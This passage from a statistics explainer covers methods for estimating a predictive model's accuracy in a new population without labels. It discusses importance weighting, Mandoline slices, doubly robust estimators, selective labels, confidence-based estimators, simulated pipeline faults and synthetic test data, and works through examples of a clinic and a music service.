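The 95% interval for accuracy in the town therefore runs from about 75% to 85%. This is a little wider than 360 equally weighted patients would give, because the model's results vary most on the patients with the largest weights. Rejection sampling, with its 200 patients, gives a somewhat larger standard error of about 2.8 points. None of these figures accounts for the model possibly being less accurate on the town's older patients than on the clinic's.

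The effective sample size falls quickly as more inputs shift. If a single input follows a bell curve whose centre moves by one standard deviation, the effective sample size falls by a factor of e, from 1,000 to 368. With several independent inputs, these factors multiply, so twenty inputs that each move by half a standard deviation reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to 7. If an input's standard deviation is also more than about 1.4 times as large in the target population, the variance of the weights is infinite.

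A common remedy is to cap the weights. If the clinic's tester caps them at 3, the older patients' share of the total weight falls from 50% to 300/800, or 37.5%. The effective sample size rises to 543 and the standard error falls to 1.8 points, but the forecast becomes 82.5%, which is 2.5 points too high even if every assumption holds. The added bias outweighs the gain in precision here. Capping would be more useful if a single patient carried a tenth of the total weight, since whether the model was right about that patient would then move the forecast by 10 points. Capping pulls the forecast towards the source result, so the forecast tends to be too optimistic when the model does worse on cases that are more common in the target.

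### Weighting on a few slices of the data

Capping extreme weights doesn't remove their cause, which is often an input unrelated to the model's accuracy. Suppose all the clinic's records date from one year and all the town's from the next. A classifier that receives the date can separate the two sets perfectly, which makes the weights unusable, even though the date is unrelated to who is ill.

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) propose in *MANDOLINE* that testers name the differences they think matter and compute weights from those alone. They sort the properties of a case into four groups: relevant properties that change between source and target and that the tester knows about (g), relevant ones that change without the tester knowing (h), irrelevant ones that change (a), and ones that don't change (b). If h is empty, the weight p_t(g)/p_s(g) gives the same target loss as a weight based on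 all the properties.

The tester describes g with short yes-or-no programs called slicing functions. One might check whether an online comment contains the word "man" or "men". Mandoline then fits weights of the form

w(g) ∝ exp(δ · φ(g)),

where φ(g) lists the slices and some pairs of slices, and δ holds the coefficients that bring the reweighted source closest to the target. Since a keyword is only a rough guide to what a comment is about, testers can also enter how often they expect each slice to be wrong, and the fitting procedure corrects for it.

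The estimate has some bias if the slices miss a relevant change or if the stated error rates are wrong. In exchange the weights can't grow without limit, because a handful of yes-or-no answers has only a finite number of combinations. The average errors in three tests, in percentage points, were:

| Test | No adjustment | Classifier weights on all features | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face photographs, from 1% blurry to 30% blurry | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
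| Online comments, changed mix of groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Logical relation between two sentences, from one collection to a more varied one | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

In the first two tests, the researchers created the shift along the same properties they used as slices, so h was empty by design. Even so, ordinary classifier weights did better than Mandoline on the comments. The third test is more informative because the two collections (SNLI and MNLI) already differed. Across eight models, the largest error was 5.9 points for Mandoline and 17.9 for classifier weights. The slices in this test were based on which answer the model gave and how uncertain it was, not on the sentences themselves.

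Mandoline also ranked the eight models fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.786. It misordered only the three best, whose real accuracies were within one point of each other. This tau means that 3 of the 28 pairs were in the wrong order, so those three models must have been ranked in exactly reverse order.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of slices. In a harder test, every target case was a sentence pair designed to trick models that rely on shared words. The average error was 16.9 points with a single slice, for shared words, and 5.9 after adding slices for negation, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty. Classifier weights gave an error of 1.2, and using the classifier's output as one more slice reduced the error to 0.6. Chen, Goel and colleagues could compare these sets of slices because they had the target labels. A tester without those labels cannot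 tell whether a plausible set of slices is off by 17 points or by 6.

### Adding a model of the errors

Instead of weighting source cases, a tester can fit a model m(x) that predicts the loss for a patient with inputs x, using the labelled source data, and then average m(x) over the target's unlabelled records. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, combine this with weighting:

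(1/n_t) Σ_target m(xⱼ) + (1/n_s) Σ_source w(xᵢ) · (ℓᵢ − m(xᵢ)).

The first sum is the prediction for the target. The second corrects that prediction by measuring how wrong m was on source cases that resemble the target. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because, in large samples, it gives the right answer if either the set of weights or the model m is right.

In the clinic example, with accuracy in place of loss, suppose m puts the accuracy for older patients at 80% when it is 70%. Averaging m over the town's patients gives 85%. On the clinic's older patients, m is 10 points too high. They make up a tenth of the clinic and have a weight of 5, so the correction is −10 × 0.1 × 5 = −5 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 80%. If m is right, its errors average out to zero, and so does the correction, even if the weights are wrong. If m is wrong and the older patients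 also get a weight of 3 instead of 5, the correction is only −3 points and the estimate is 82%. The remaining error depends on the product of the two mistakes, so it is small when both are small.

In simulations by Morrison and colleagues, the unadjusted source loss underestimated the target loss by 12%. The doubly robust estimator was unbiased when only one of its two parts was wrong, but biased when both were. With flexible curves for both parts, its bias was about 1%. This robustness protects against a poor choice of statistical model, but not against a change in P(Y|X), which would make m wrong for the target however well it fits the source.

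They then applied the methods to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The source was an American screening trial with 25,825 participants, half of whom they used to fit the model. The target was everyone in the United States who met the trial's entry criteria, represented by 189 people from a national health survey. The trial's participants were better educated and less diverse than this group. The performance measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better:

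| Method | Estimated Brier score in the target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Model of the loss | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three estimates indicated substantially worse performance than the unadjusted score from the trial did. Nobody can check these estimates, because the survey didn't follow people to find out who developed cancer. All three methods came close to the true score when the researchers split the trial into an artificial source and target, but the researchers had designed that split to satisfy covariate shift.

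### Measures that compare pairs of patients

The AUROC, which the clinical literature usually shortens to AUC, is an average over pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, not over single cases. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, worked out how to estimate it for a target without outcomes. The weighted version multiplies the weights of the two patients:

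AUC_t = Σ wᵢwⱼ · 1[f(xᵢ) > f(xⱼ)] / Σ wᵢwⱼ,

where i runs over the sick source patients, j runs over the healthy ones, and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At the clinic, a pair of older patients gets a weight of 25, a mixed pair 2.8 and a pair of younger patients 0.31. A pair of older patients therefore counts 81 times as much as a pair of younger ones, which makes the estimate very dependent on the few older patients who are sick.

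The AUC can change between populations even if the model ranks patients equally well within each age group. When age is a strong predictor of disease, the model can easily rank a sick 80-year-old above a healthy 30-year-old, and a population with fewer such pairs will have a lower AUC. *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking* (Liu, Mao and Wang, 2025) therefore ties each AUC to a stated target population before comparing studies.

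*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) extends these methods to data from several studies and to measures such as sensitivity, the share of sick people the model flags. Each kind of target patient then has to appear in at least one of the studies, which is an easier condition to meet than having every kind appear in one clinic's data.

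They also relax the assumption that P(Y|X) stays the same, for a target where the tester knows how common the disease is overall. They allow the odds of disease to differ from the source by the same factor for every patient. Suppose 10% of the clinic's younger patients are sick and 30% of the older ones. Covariate shift then implies that 20% of the town is sick. If a public register shows that 25% is sick, the odds must be about 1.36 times as high, which makes the rates 13% and 37%. A single factor can't represent a change confined to one group, such as the older smokers who couldn't be identified from the town's records. If the tester doesn't know how common the disease is, they have to guess the factor. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, by Steingrimsson, Robertson and colleagues, describes the assumption that P(Y|X) stays the same as untestable and sometimes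 controversial, and suggests examining how violations would change the estimate.

### When only selected people have a known outcome

In the clinic example, every patient had a diagnosis. In many datasets, an earlier decision determined whose outcome was recorded, which is called the selective labels problem. A bank finds out whether people repay loans only if it lends to them, and a hospital knows a patient's troponin level (a sign of heart damage) only if a doctor ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston (2026) correct for this problem and for covariate shift at the same time in *Beyond the Training Distribution*.

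Let D be 1 for a source patient with a known outcome and 0 for any other, and let π_S(x) be the probability that a source patient with inputs x has one. Their formula for the target loss is

E_t[ℓ] = E_s[ (p_t(X) / p_s(X)) · (D / π_S(X)) · ℓ ].

The first factor is the usual importance weight. The second makes each patient with a known outcome also represent similar patients without one. Suppose the clinic had confirmed the diagnosis for 450 of its 900 younger patients but only 20 of its 100 older ones. Each older patient with a confirmed diagnosis would get a weight of 5/0.2 = 25, and each younger one a weight of 0.556/0.5 = 1.1. The effective sample size would drop to 77, and the standard error of the forecast for the town would rise to 5.2 points.

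The formula requires four assumptions:

- Among source patients with the same recorded inputs, those with a known outcome have the same distribution of outcomes as those without (selection on observables).
- P(Y|X) is the same in source and target (covariate shift).
- Every source patient had at least some minimum chance of having a recorded outcome (positivity).
- The ratio p_t(x)/p_s(x) has an upper limit (bounded likelihood ratio).

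The data can't be used to test the first two. The first fails, for example, if doctors order a test for patients who look pale but don't record the pallor.

Ulichney and Coston use a doubly robust estimator. In the pool of source and target records, let g(x) be the probability that a record with inputs x comes from the target, π(x) the probability that it comes from a source patient with a known outcome, and μ(x) the expected loss, learned from the source patients with known outcomes. The estimate is

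(1/n_t) · [ Σ_target μ(xⱼ) + Σ_labelled source (g(xᵢ)/π(xᵢ)) · (ℓᵢ − μ(xᵢ)) ].

They estimate the three functions on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that overfitting in the first part doesn't bias the result. As in the clinic example, the remaining bias comes from products of estimation errors, so machine-learning methods whose estimates converge slowly can still give valid confidence intervals.

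#### The hospital experiments

The experiments use eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. The source is hospital 208, whose patients are close to the database average. Of the three target hospitals, hospital 443 has younger patients and more African Americans, 199 has more white patients and a typical age profile, and 283 has older patients and more people whose ethnicity is unknown or "other".

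In the first experiment, the researchers used real patients with 26 real inputs but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true answer. They made older patients more likely to have the outcome and trained a model once, on 1,095 patients from hospital 208. The test set had 730 other patients from that hospital, about 30% of whom had labeled outcomes. The researchers then made the oldest patients less and less likely to be labeled while keeping the overall share at 30%, and repeated each setting 20 times. They compared four estimators: their own, one that corrects only for covariate shift (adapted from Morrison and colleagues), one that corrects only for selective labels, and a simple one that multiplies the weights for both corrections without modeling the loss.

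Their estimator had the least bias in all three target hospitals. Correcting for covariate shift alone overestimated the model's error in every hospital, and by more as selection grew stronger. Correcting for selective labels alone was roughly accurate when the target resembled the source, but not in the other hospitals. Multiplying the weights also gave biased estimates. The methods differed less clearly in total error, which includes random variation. By that measure, correcting for covariate shift alone did about as well as their estimator at hospital 443, and correcting for selective labels alone did so at hospital 199. At hospital 283, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best.

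The advantage might be much smaller with more data or a finer model of the loss. The estimator for covariate shift alone would also give the right answer in large samples if its model of the loss were right, so its bias comes from errors in that model. The model could distinguish only a few kinds of patient, because only about 220 source patients had a known outcome and the researchers fitted decision trees that needed at least 50 patients in each final group.

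The second experiment used real outcomes from four laboratory tests, which patients had only if a doctor ordered them: two markers of heart trouble (BNP and troponin-I), a marker of muscle damage, and low blood oxygen. For BNP at hospitals 443 and 199 and for blood oxygen at hospital 199, the new method estimated a much larger error than either the unadjusted source figure or the correction for selective labels alone. It is unknown which estimate is most accurate, because the untested patients have no outcomes. The first assumption is also doubtful here, because a doctor who orders a troponin test has usually noticed something about the patient that the inputs (demographics, admission characteristics and the type of intensive-care unit) leave out.

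#### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

Ulichney and Coston also violated each assumption in turn, using fully simulated data:

| Violation | Result |
|---|---|
| A hidden variable affects both the outcome and who has a known one | Bias grows for every method |
| P(Y\|X) differs in the target | Bias grows for every method |
| Nobody in one extreme region of the source has a known outcome | Only the correction for selective labels alone becomes biased |
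| Part of the target lies far from most source cases | The new method has the least bias and the lowest total error |

The new method did well under mild hidden selection, but under this violation and under a change in P(Y|X) it was no better than multiplying the weights. The third result is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers removed the outcomes at the low end of the source, whereas the target in their simulations usually lies towards the high end. The removal probably affected few target cases, which would explain why only the method that estimates performance in the source went wrong. The problem would be much bigger if the target had many such cases, for example if a clinic never tested its oldest patients and the town had many of them.

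### Using the model's own confidence

Besides averaging the model's confidence over the unlabelled target cases, testers can estimate accuracy from it in two ways. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's accuracy on the source data, then takes the share of target cases above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy. *Difference of confidences* (DoC) resamples the source data to create artificial shifts, fits a line relating the change in average confidence to the change in accuracy, and uses that line to estimate accuracy on the target.

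All of these methods require the relation between confidence and correctness to be the same in both populations. Calibration on source data doesn't guarantee this, even under pure covariate shift. A model that assigns 88% confidence to every prediction is perfectly calibrated at the clinic, where 88% of its predictions are correct. In the town, its average confidence is still 88%, but its accuracy is 80%.

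Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct this with importance weights. Their method, PAPE, weights the source cases to resemble the target, uses them to recalibrate the model's probabilities, and then averages the results over the target. In the example, it would turn the 88% into 80%. They prove that the error in the estimated accuracy is at most the average calibration error remaining in the target. PAPE's estimates also tend to vary less than those from plain importance weighting, because it averages probabilities instead of outcomes of 0 or 1.

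They tested it on 959 combinations of US census data and model. Each model learned from 2015 data for one state, the estimators used 2016 data, and the targets were batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the standard error that sampling alone would cause in a batch of that size. F1 combines the share of flagged people who are true cases with the share of true cases who are flagged.

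| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| DoC | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Confidence, calibrated on the source | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Random variation between batches would produce an error of about 0.8 even if the model's true performance never changed, so the best methods had little room to improve. ATC and DoC did badly on metrics other than accuracy, but they were designed only for accuracy. The ranking may not hold elsewhere. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found in simulations that plain average confidence often beat more complex estimators, but that the best choice depended heavily on the case.

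These targets were also fairly easy, since each was the same state a year or two later. The WhyShift results showed that moving a model to a different state or country is harder, and PAPE fails when P(Y|X) changes. Reweighting can also fail when P(Y|X) stays the same. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports that, in simulated covariate shifts with linear models, SEES and other existing estimators did worst when performance changed a lot, while its own reweighting method had the smallest errors throughout. Like any method that needs the ratio p_t(x)/p_s(x), PAPE also requires more labelled data as the number of inputs grows, and Białek and colleagues expect it to work best with few inputs.

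## What if the data are recorded differently while the population stays the same?

Reweighting changes how much each record counts but not the values recorded in it. It therefore helps little if the town's patients are just like the clinic's but the town's blood pressure monitors read ten points higher. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) describe a fictional example in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. A sepsis model performs badly at a new hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution, and importance weighting hardly helps. Investigators then notice that the two hospitals use different monitors, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

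Recording gaps can be large in practice. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, examined the records of 121,329 adults whom a regional healthcare provider had tested for COVID-19. Only 40.5% had a vaccination on record, although the region's true share was between 75.7% and 90.3% according to public data. Many people had probably been vaccinated at pharmacies or stadiums. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in the patients.

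In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied a hospital that replaced its record system in 2008. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. When a model used the raw codes to predict deaths in intensive care, its AUROC fell by 0.29. When the researchers grouped old and new codes by clinical meaning, it fell by only 0.06.

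### Lost interest or lost records

Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose the records suddenly show many more subscribers with no listening activity. These subscribers may have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave. Or the join, the step that looks up each subscriber's listening events in another table, may have failed and written a zero wherever it found no match. In that case, the affected subscribers still listen as much as before and are no more likely to leave.

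Let X be a user's real features and X\* the recorded ones. When users lose interest, the population, P(X, Y), changes, whereas the failed join changes P(X\*|X), the way the pipeline turns real features into recorded ones.

A hypothetical service has 1,000 subscribers with known outcomes. 800 are active, and 10% of them leave, while 200 are inactive, and 60% of them leave. The model predicts that subscribers with zero recorded activity will leave and the rest will stay. It is correct for 720 active and 120 inactive subscribers, or 84% overall. Later, the share with zero recorded activity rises from 20% to 40%.

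If users have lost interest, and the newly inactive behave like earlier inactive users, accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. If instead the join has failed for a random quarter of users, 200 active users have a false zero. The model predicts that all 200 will leave and is right about only 20, so accuracy is (540 + 20 + 120)/1,000 = 68%.

Importance weighting on recorded activity gives 78% in both cases. After the join failure, this estimate is 10 points too high because covariate shift no longer holds for the recorded data. A user with a recorded zero now has a 35% chance of leaving, down from 60%, although P(Y|X) has not changed. Label shift fails too, because active users who stay now often have a recorded zero. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) tested three label-shift estimators on data with a changed measurement process and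 found that they recovered little of the improvement that knowing the true outcome frequencies would have brought.

Optimal transport is the problem of turning one distribution into another with the least total change, usually measured by how far the records' values have to move. To estimate performance, a tester uses the solution to pair each unlabelled target record with a labelled source record, and uses the source record's outcome as the missing label.

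In the example, the plan with the least total movement shifts 200 active users to zero and leaves everyone else in place. The 200 keep their old outcomes, so the estimate is 68% whether the zeros come from the join failure or from users losing interest. That is exactly right for the join failure and 10 points too low if users lost interest.

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, bound the error of this method. If moving a case changes its outcome probabilities by at most ε, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimated loss is off by at most 2ε. They simulated faults such as specks on a camera lens, and the borrowed label was right more than 85% of the time for every fault. But users who lose interest go from a 10% to a 60% chance of leaving, so ε is 0.5 and the bound is 1, the largest error possible.

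Leest and colleagues found the same reversal with a real churn dataset. They simulated lost interest by sampling more of the less active users, and a failed join by setting activity to zero in a random half of the rows. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
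| User behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The 0.01 comes from a test that favors importance weighting, because resampling users by activity creates the kind of shift the method assumes. When both changes happened at once, assuming that F1 would stay the same gave the best prediction, probably because the two changes pushed F1 in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

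### Reproducing the fault on labelled data

Flagging missing values removes some of the ambiguity. Zhou and colleagues prove that covariate shift holds again if the inputs include these flags, provided that values go missing at random or with a probability that depends only on fully recorded inputs. A new fault still leaves an overlap problem. If the join never failed in the source data, no labelled record there has the flag, so there are no flagged records to reweight.

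Leest and colleagues create the missing records themselves. Their method has four steps:

1. Find out from the pipeline's logs what has gone wrong and how often.
2. Damage the labelled source records in the same way.
3. Weight those records to match the target population, using only variables that the fault did not touch.
4. Run the unchanged model on the damaged records and score it against the known outcomes.

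The estimate is the same weighted average as in ordinary reweighting, with the damaged records in place of the originals.

The tester damages the records differently for each fault, and none of these methods requires target outcomes. If a table fails to join, the tester blanks all its features in the right share of records, then fills the gaps as the live pipeline would. If a daily summary has stopped updating, the tester replaces each user's features with the older values that the pipeline would have served. If the mapping from payment codes to payment types has changed, the tester learns the new mapping from target records and applies it to the source codes.

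We can split the 1,000 subscribers by whether their subscription renews automatically. The billing system records this, so the failed join doesn't affect it. The logs show that the join failed for a quarter of users. In the target, 70% of users renew manually, compared with 40% in the source. The weights are 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for manual renewal and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for automatic renewal.

| Renewal | Real activity | Source users | Right without fault | Right with fault | Weight |
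|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Active | 560 | 540 | 410 | 0.5 |
| Automatic | None | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Manual | Active | 240 | 180 | 150 | 1.75 |
| Manual | None | 160 | 90 | 90 | 1.75 |

In the top row, 20 of the 560 users leave. The tester sets activity to zero for a random 140 of them, and the model is now right about only 5 of those. It is still right about 405 of the other 420, which makes 410. The inactive users already had zeros, so the fault doesn't affect them. The estimated accuracy is

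[0.5 × (410 + 30) + 1.75 × (150 + 90)] / 1,000 = 64%.

Reproducing the fault without the weights would give 68%. Ordinary importance weighting on renewal type and recorded activity would give 72%.

The 64% is right only if users with the same renewal type are otherwise unchanged. If manual renewers had also become less active, weighting by renewal type would not account for that change. A log of the rows the join missed would partly solve this problem. If the failures were random, the intact rows still represent the whole target population, so the tester can also use their activity values to calculate the weights.

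### Tests with simulated faults

Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a collection of yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields such as finance and medicine. Each dataset contains two populations, such as two sets of regions, which the researchers mixed in different proportions to make the source and target data. They also used three datasets that span time, covering music-service cancellations, New York taxi trip durations and loan defaults. The population differences were real, but the researchers introduced the recording faults themselves.

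The table gives average estimation errors, multiplied by 100. The performance measure is F1, except for taxi trips, where it is the mean absolute error of the logarithm of trip duration. "Weights only" uses the untouched variables without reproducing the fault, and "fault only" reproduces the fault without using the untouched variables.

| Fault and dataset | No change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Weights only | Fault only | Combined |
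|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: TableShift | 4.81 | 3.99 | 12.22 | 3.80 | 3.95 | **2.63** |
| Missing: music | 11.21 | 9.87 | 15.71 | 9.51 | 10.23 | **6.84** |
| Missing: taxi | 3.82 | 3.58 | 12.70 | 3.57 | 1.42 | **1.18** |
| Missing: loans | **2.90** | 3.45 | 4.22 | 3.29 | 3.08 | 3.39 |
| Out of date: music | 11.37 | 16.96 | 16.22 | 9.02 | 11.57 | **8.46** |
| Out of date: taxi | 1.67 | 1.54 | 13.40 | 1.49 | 1.46 | **1.30** |
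| Inconsistent: TableShift | 4.53 | 3.71 | 12.28 | 3.62 | 4.00 | **2.70** |
| Inconsistent: music | 11.30 | 10.18 | 16.74 | 8.32 | 11.28 | **7.56** |
| Inconsistent: taxi | 13.09 | 12.83 | 12.65 | 12.85 | 1.99 | **1.37** |
| Inconsistent: loans | 3.33 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 3.77 | **3.18** | 3.41 |

Across all performance measures, the combined method had the smallest error in 27 of 30 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions are the loan results in the table. For missing loan data, assuming that F1 hadn't changed gave a smaller error than the combined method. But the combined method cut the error in estimated accuracy on the same data from 6.71 to 1.46 points, so the best method can depend on the performance measure. The third exception was the AUROC for the music service with out-of-date data, where ordinary importance weighting had a slightly smaller error (6.43 against 6.55).

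With inconsistent taxi data, nearly all the improvement came from reproducing the fault. For the music service, most of the improvement came from the weights, and the combined estimate of F1 was still off by about 7 to 8 points. An error that large makes the estimated F1 level a poor basis for decisions, even though it is more accurate than the alternatives.

These tests gave the method favourable conditions. In the main experiments, the researchers specified exactly which fault had occurred. They also removed values at random and simulated the missing values in the same way. A real join might fail mostly for new accounts, and removing values from a random quarter of the source records would not reproduce that pattern.

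A tester who knows only how many measurements are missing could misjudge how much a model's performance will suffer, because the pattern of missing measurements can also matter. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, deleted about three quarters of the measurements from intensive-care records and reran unchanged models that predict death. Every comparison kept the same number of measurements per patient. For a model that used the timing and frequency of measurements, the log loss (which penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily) was 0.043 lower when the remaining measurements were spread over the 48-hour period than when they were chosen at random. For a model without those inputs, the difference was only 0.007.

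To test incomplete knowledge of the faults, Leest and colleagues introduced four at once and reproduced only some of them. The error shrank with each fault they identified, and identifying one was enough to beat importance weighting on every dataset and measure. They did not test the effect of identifying the wrong fault.

Many companies have at least some of the necessary information. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), 37 practitioners from seven organisations described in focus groups how they collect signals from their data pipelines and about their customers. Without such logs, the tester has to infer the cause from the data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, do this for medical images, where a new scanner can change a model's outputs much as a rise in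 disease does. They estimate the new disease frequency, resample the source images to match it, and compare image features. If a difference remains, they conclude that the images have changed. In their experiments, this accurately distinguished changes in the images from changes in disease frequency. However, they also count a different mix of patients as a change in the images, so a tester could not conclude from the result alone that the scanner was responsible.

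### Predicting what a repair would gain

The same procedure can estimate how much performance would improve if engineers fixed a fault. The tester builds two test sets, one with the fault and one without it, and keeps the target population and all other faults the same. The difference between the model's scores on the two sets is the estimated improvement.

For the invented service, the weighted accuracy without the fault is [0.5 × 570 + 1.75 × 270]/1,000 = 75.8%. Repairing the join should therefore raise accuracy by about 12 points. Without the weights, the estimate would be 84 − 68 = 16 points, which is what the repair would have gained among the source users.

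In the experiments, weighting for the target population reduced the average error of the estimated gain for every combination of dataset, fault and measure. With missing data at the music service, the error in the estimated F1 gain was 1.55 points with the weights, 2.36 without them and 3.25 for a forecast of no gain. The error in the estimate of F1 itself was larger, at 6.84 points, partly because a mistake that affects both test sets equally cancels out in the gain.

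Leest and colleagues also followed the music service's model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults, with true outcomes arriving only after 37 days. On average, their estimates of the model's performance were closer than those from importance weighting. But both methods missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown.

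The repair estimates helped set priorities. In week 6, the join that supplied user profiles was failing for many subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting the payment mapping had the largest estimated and measured gains. In week 9, fixing an error in the currency units was by far the most valuable repair. The combined method ranked it first but underestimated the gain, while the version without population weights predicted slight harm. By week 12, the listening data were badly out of date, but restoring them would have lowered F1 because the model would have missed more of the people who were about to leave.

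## How can a generator fill in people whom the test set barely covers?

Reweighting works badly when the clinic has seen few of the patients who matter most. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 patients are over 85 and the model is right on 14 of them. To forecast accuracy in a town where a quarter of the patients are over 85, reweighting gives each of the 20 a weight of 12.5. A quarter of the forecast then comes from an accuracy estimate of 70% with a standard error of about 10 points. Van Breugel and colleagues propose generating artificial patients over 85 instead, with a method they call 3S Testing (for "synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing").

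### Generating the test set

The method has five steps:

1. Train a conditional generator on the labelled test set. Such a generator can complete a record when it receives some of the record's values.
2. Choose the variables X_c that will shift, and the distribution they should have in the target.
3. Draw values of X_c from that distribution and let the generator fill in everything else, including the outcome.
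4. Run the unchanged model on the generated inputs and compare its predictions with the generated outcomes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for shifts of other sizes.

In step 2, ages can come from a bell curve with the target's mean and standard deviation, or from a list of the real ages of people who live there. Without such information, the tester moves one variable at a time. For a continuous variable, van Breugel and colleagues use a mean shift of size Δ, which adds Δ to every value:

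p_t(xᵢ) = p_s(xᵢ − Δ).

For a yes-or-no variable they use a logistic shift, which keeps the new proportion between 0 and 1:

logit p_t(Xᵢ = 1) = logit p_s(Xᵢ = 1) − Δ, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If 20% of the clinic's patients smoke, a logistic shift with Δ = −1 multiplies the odds of smoking by 2.7 and raises the share to 40%. In a sample report on US census data, a model that predicts who earns over $50,000 became less accurate as the average age rose and more accurate as the share of women rose.

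Most of the experiments use CTGAN as the generator. It is a pair of neural networks: one produces rows of a table, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real rows. The researchers train several versions and keep the one whose output is closest to real records they held back.

Because the generator also supplies the outcomes, the tester scores the model against diagnoses that no doctor made. Any error in the generated relationship between inputs and disease carries over into the estimated accuracy. A lack of overlap is also harder to notice than with weights, because a generator that has seen no patients over 85 will usually still produce a plausible record for a 90-year-old by extrapolating from younger people.

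### Doesn't this create information from nothing?

If only 20 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are over 85, a generator trained on all 1,000 may still be useful for producing 10,000 synthetic patients over 85, because the other 980 may also be informative about the oldest ones.

Suppose the model is right on 95% of the clinic's 800 patients with normal blood pressure and on 60% of the 200 with high blood pressure, and that these rates don't depend on age. Of the 20 patients over 85, 15 have high blood pressure. A tester can then estimate the model's accuracy for people over 85 as

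0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 95% = 69%.

The standard error of this estimate is about 4 points, compared with 10 for counting right answers among the 20. The tester used the 20 patients only to estimate how common high blood pressure is at that age, and estimated everything else from the whole clinic. A neural generator can do something similar without anyone specifying the pattern. Van Breugel and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points that lie along curves of the same shape. The generator learns the shape from the full dataset, so it needs the few points in the rare class only to locate that class's curve.

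The price is bias. If people over 85 with high blood pressure are different, and the model is right on only 40% of them, its real accuracy in this age group is 54%. The estimate of 69% is then 15 points too high, however many artificial patients the tester produces. In general, for M generated cases and a true accuracy of p, the expected squared error is roughly

bias² + variance from fitting the generator + p(1 − p)/M.

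Generating more cases shrinks only the last term. For m real cases from the same group, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/m. Generated data are therefore less accurate than the real cases when the group has enough cases of its own for a good estimate, or when it differs from everyone else in a way that the generator misses. They also help little if the generator merely copies the 20 records. The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that generators overfit disproportionately on underrepresented groups.

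Both sides of the trade appear in an appendix experiment on the census income data, in which the generator learned from the prediction model's own training data. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for a logistic regression across five racial groups:

| Group's share of the data | Generated test data | Real test data |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| 9% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
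| 3% | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 4.8 |

Across seven kinds of model, generated data gave the smaller error in 18 of 21 comparisons for the three smallest groups, while real data gave the smaller error in 10 of 14 for the two largest. Compared with using generated data alone, pooling real and generated cases roughly halved the error for the largest group but hardly changed the results for the smallest groups, where generated cases far outnumber real ones.

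In another run on the same data, with the generator trained on the test set as usual, the estimate for the 9% group was off by 17.6 points with a spread of only 0.3, so the error was mostly bias. The choice of generator also matters. CTGAN's errors for the other four groups in that run were between 0.3 and 3 points, while two other types of generator were off by 16 to 38 points on every group.

### Several generators instead of one

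A tester who treats 10,000 artificial patients as real would calculate a standard error of less than half a point. That figure leaves out the uncertainty in the generator, and the same review reports that this practice leads to severely miscalibrated confidence intervals.

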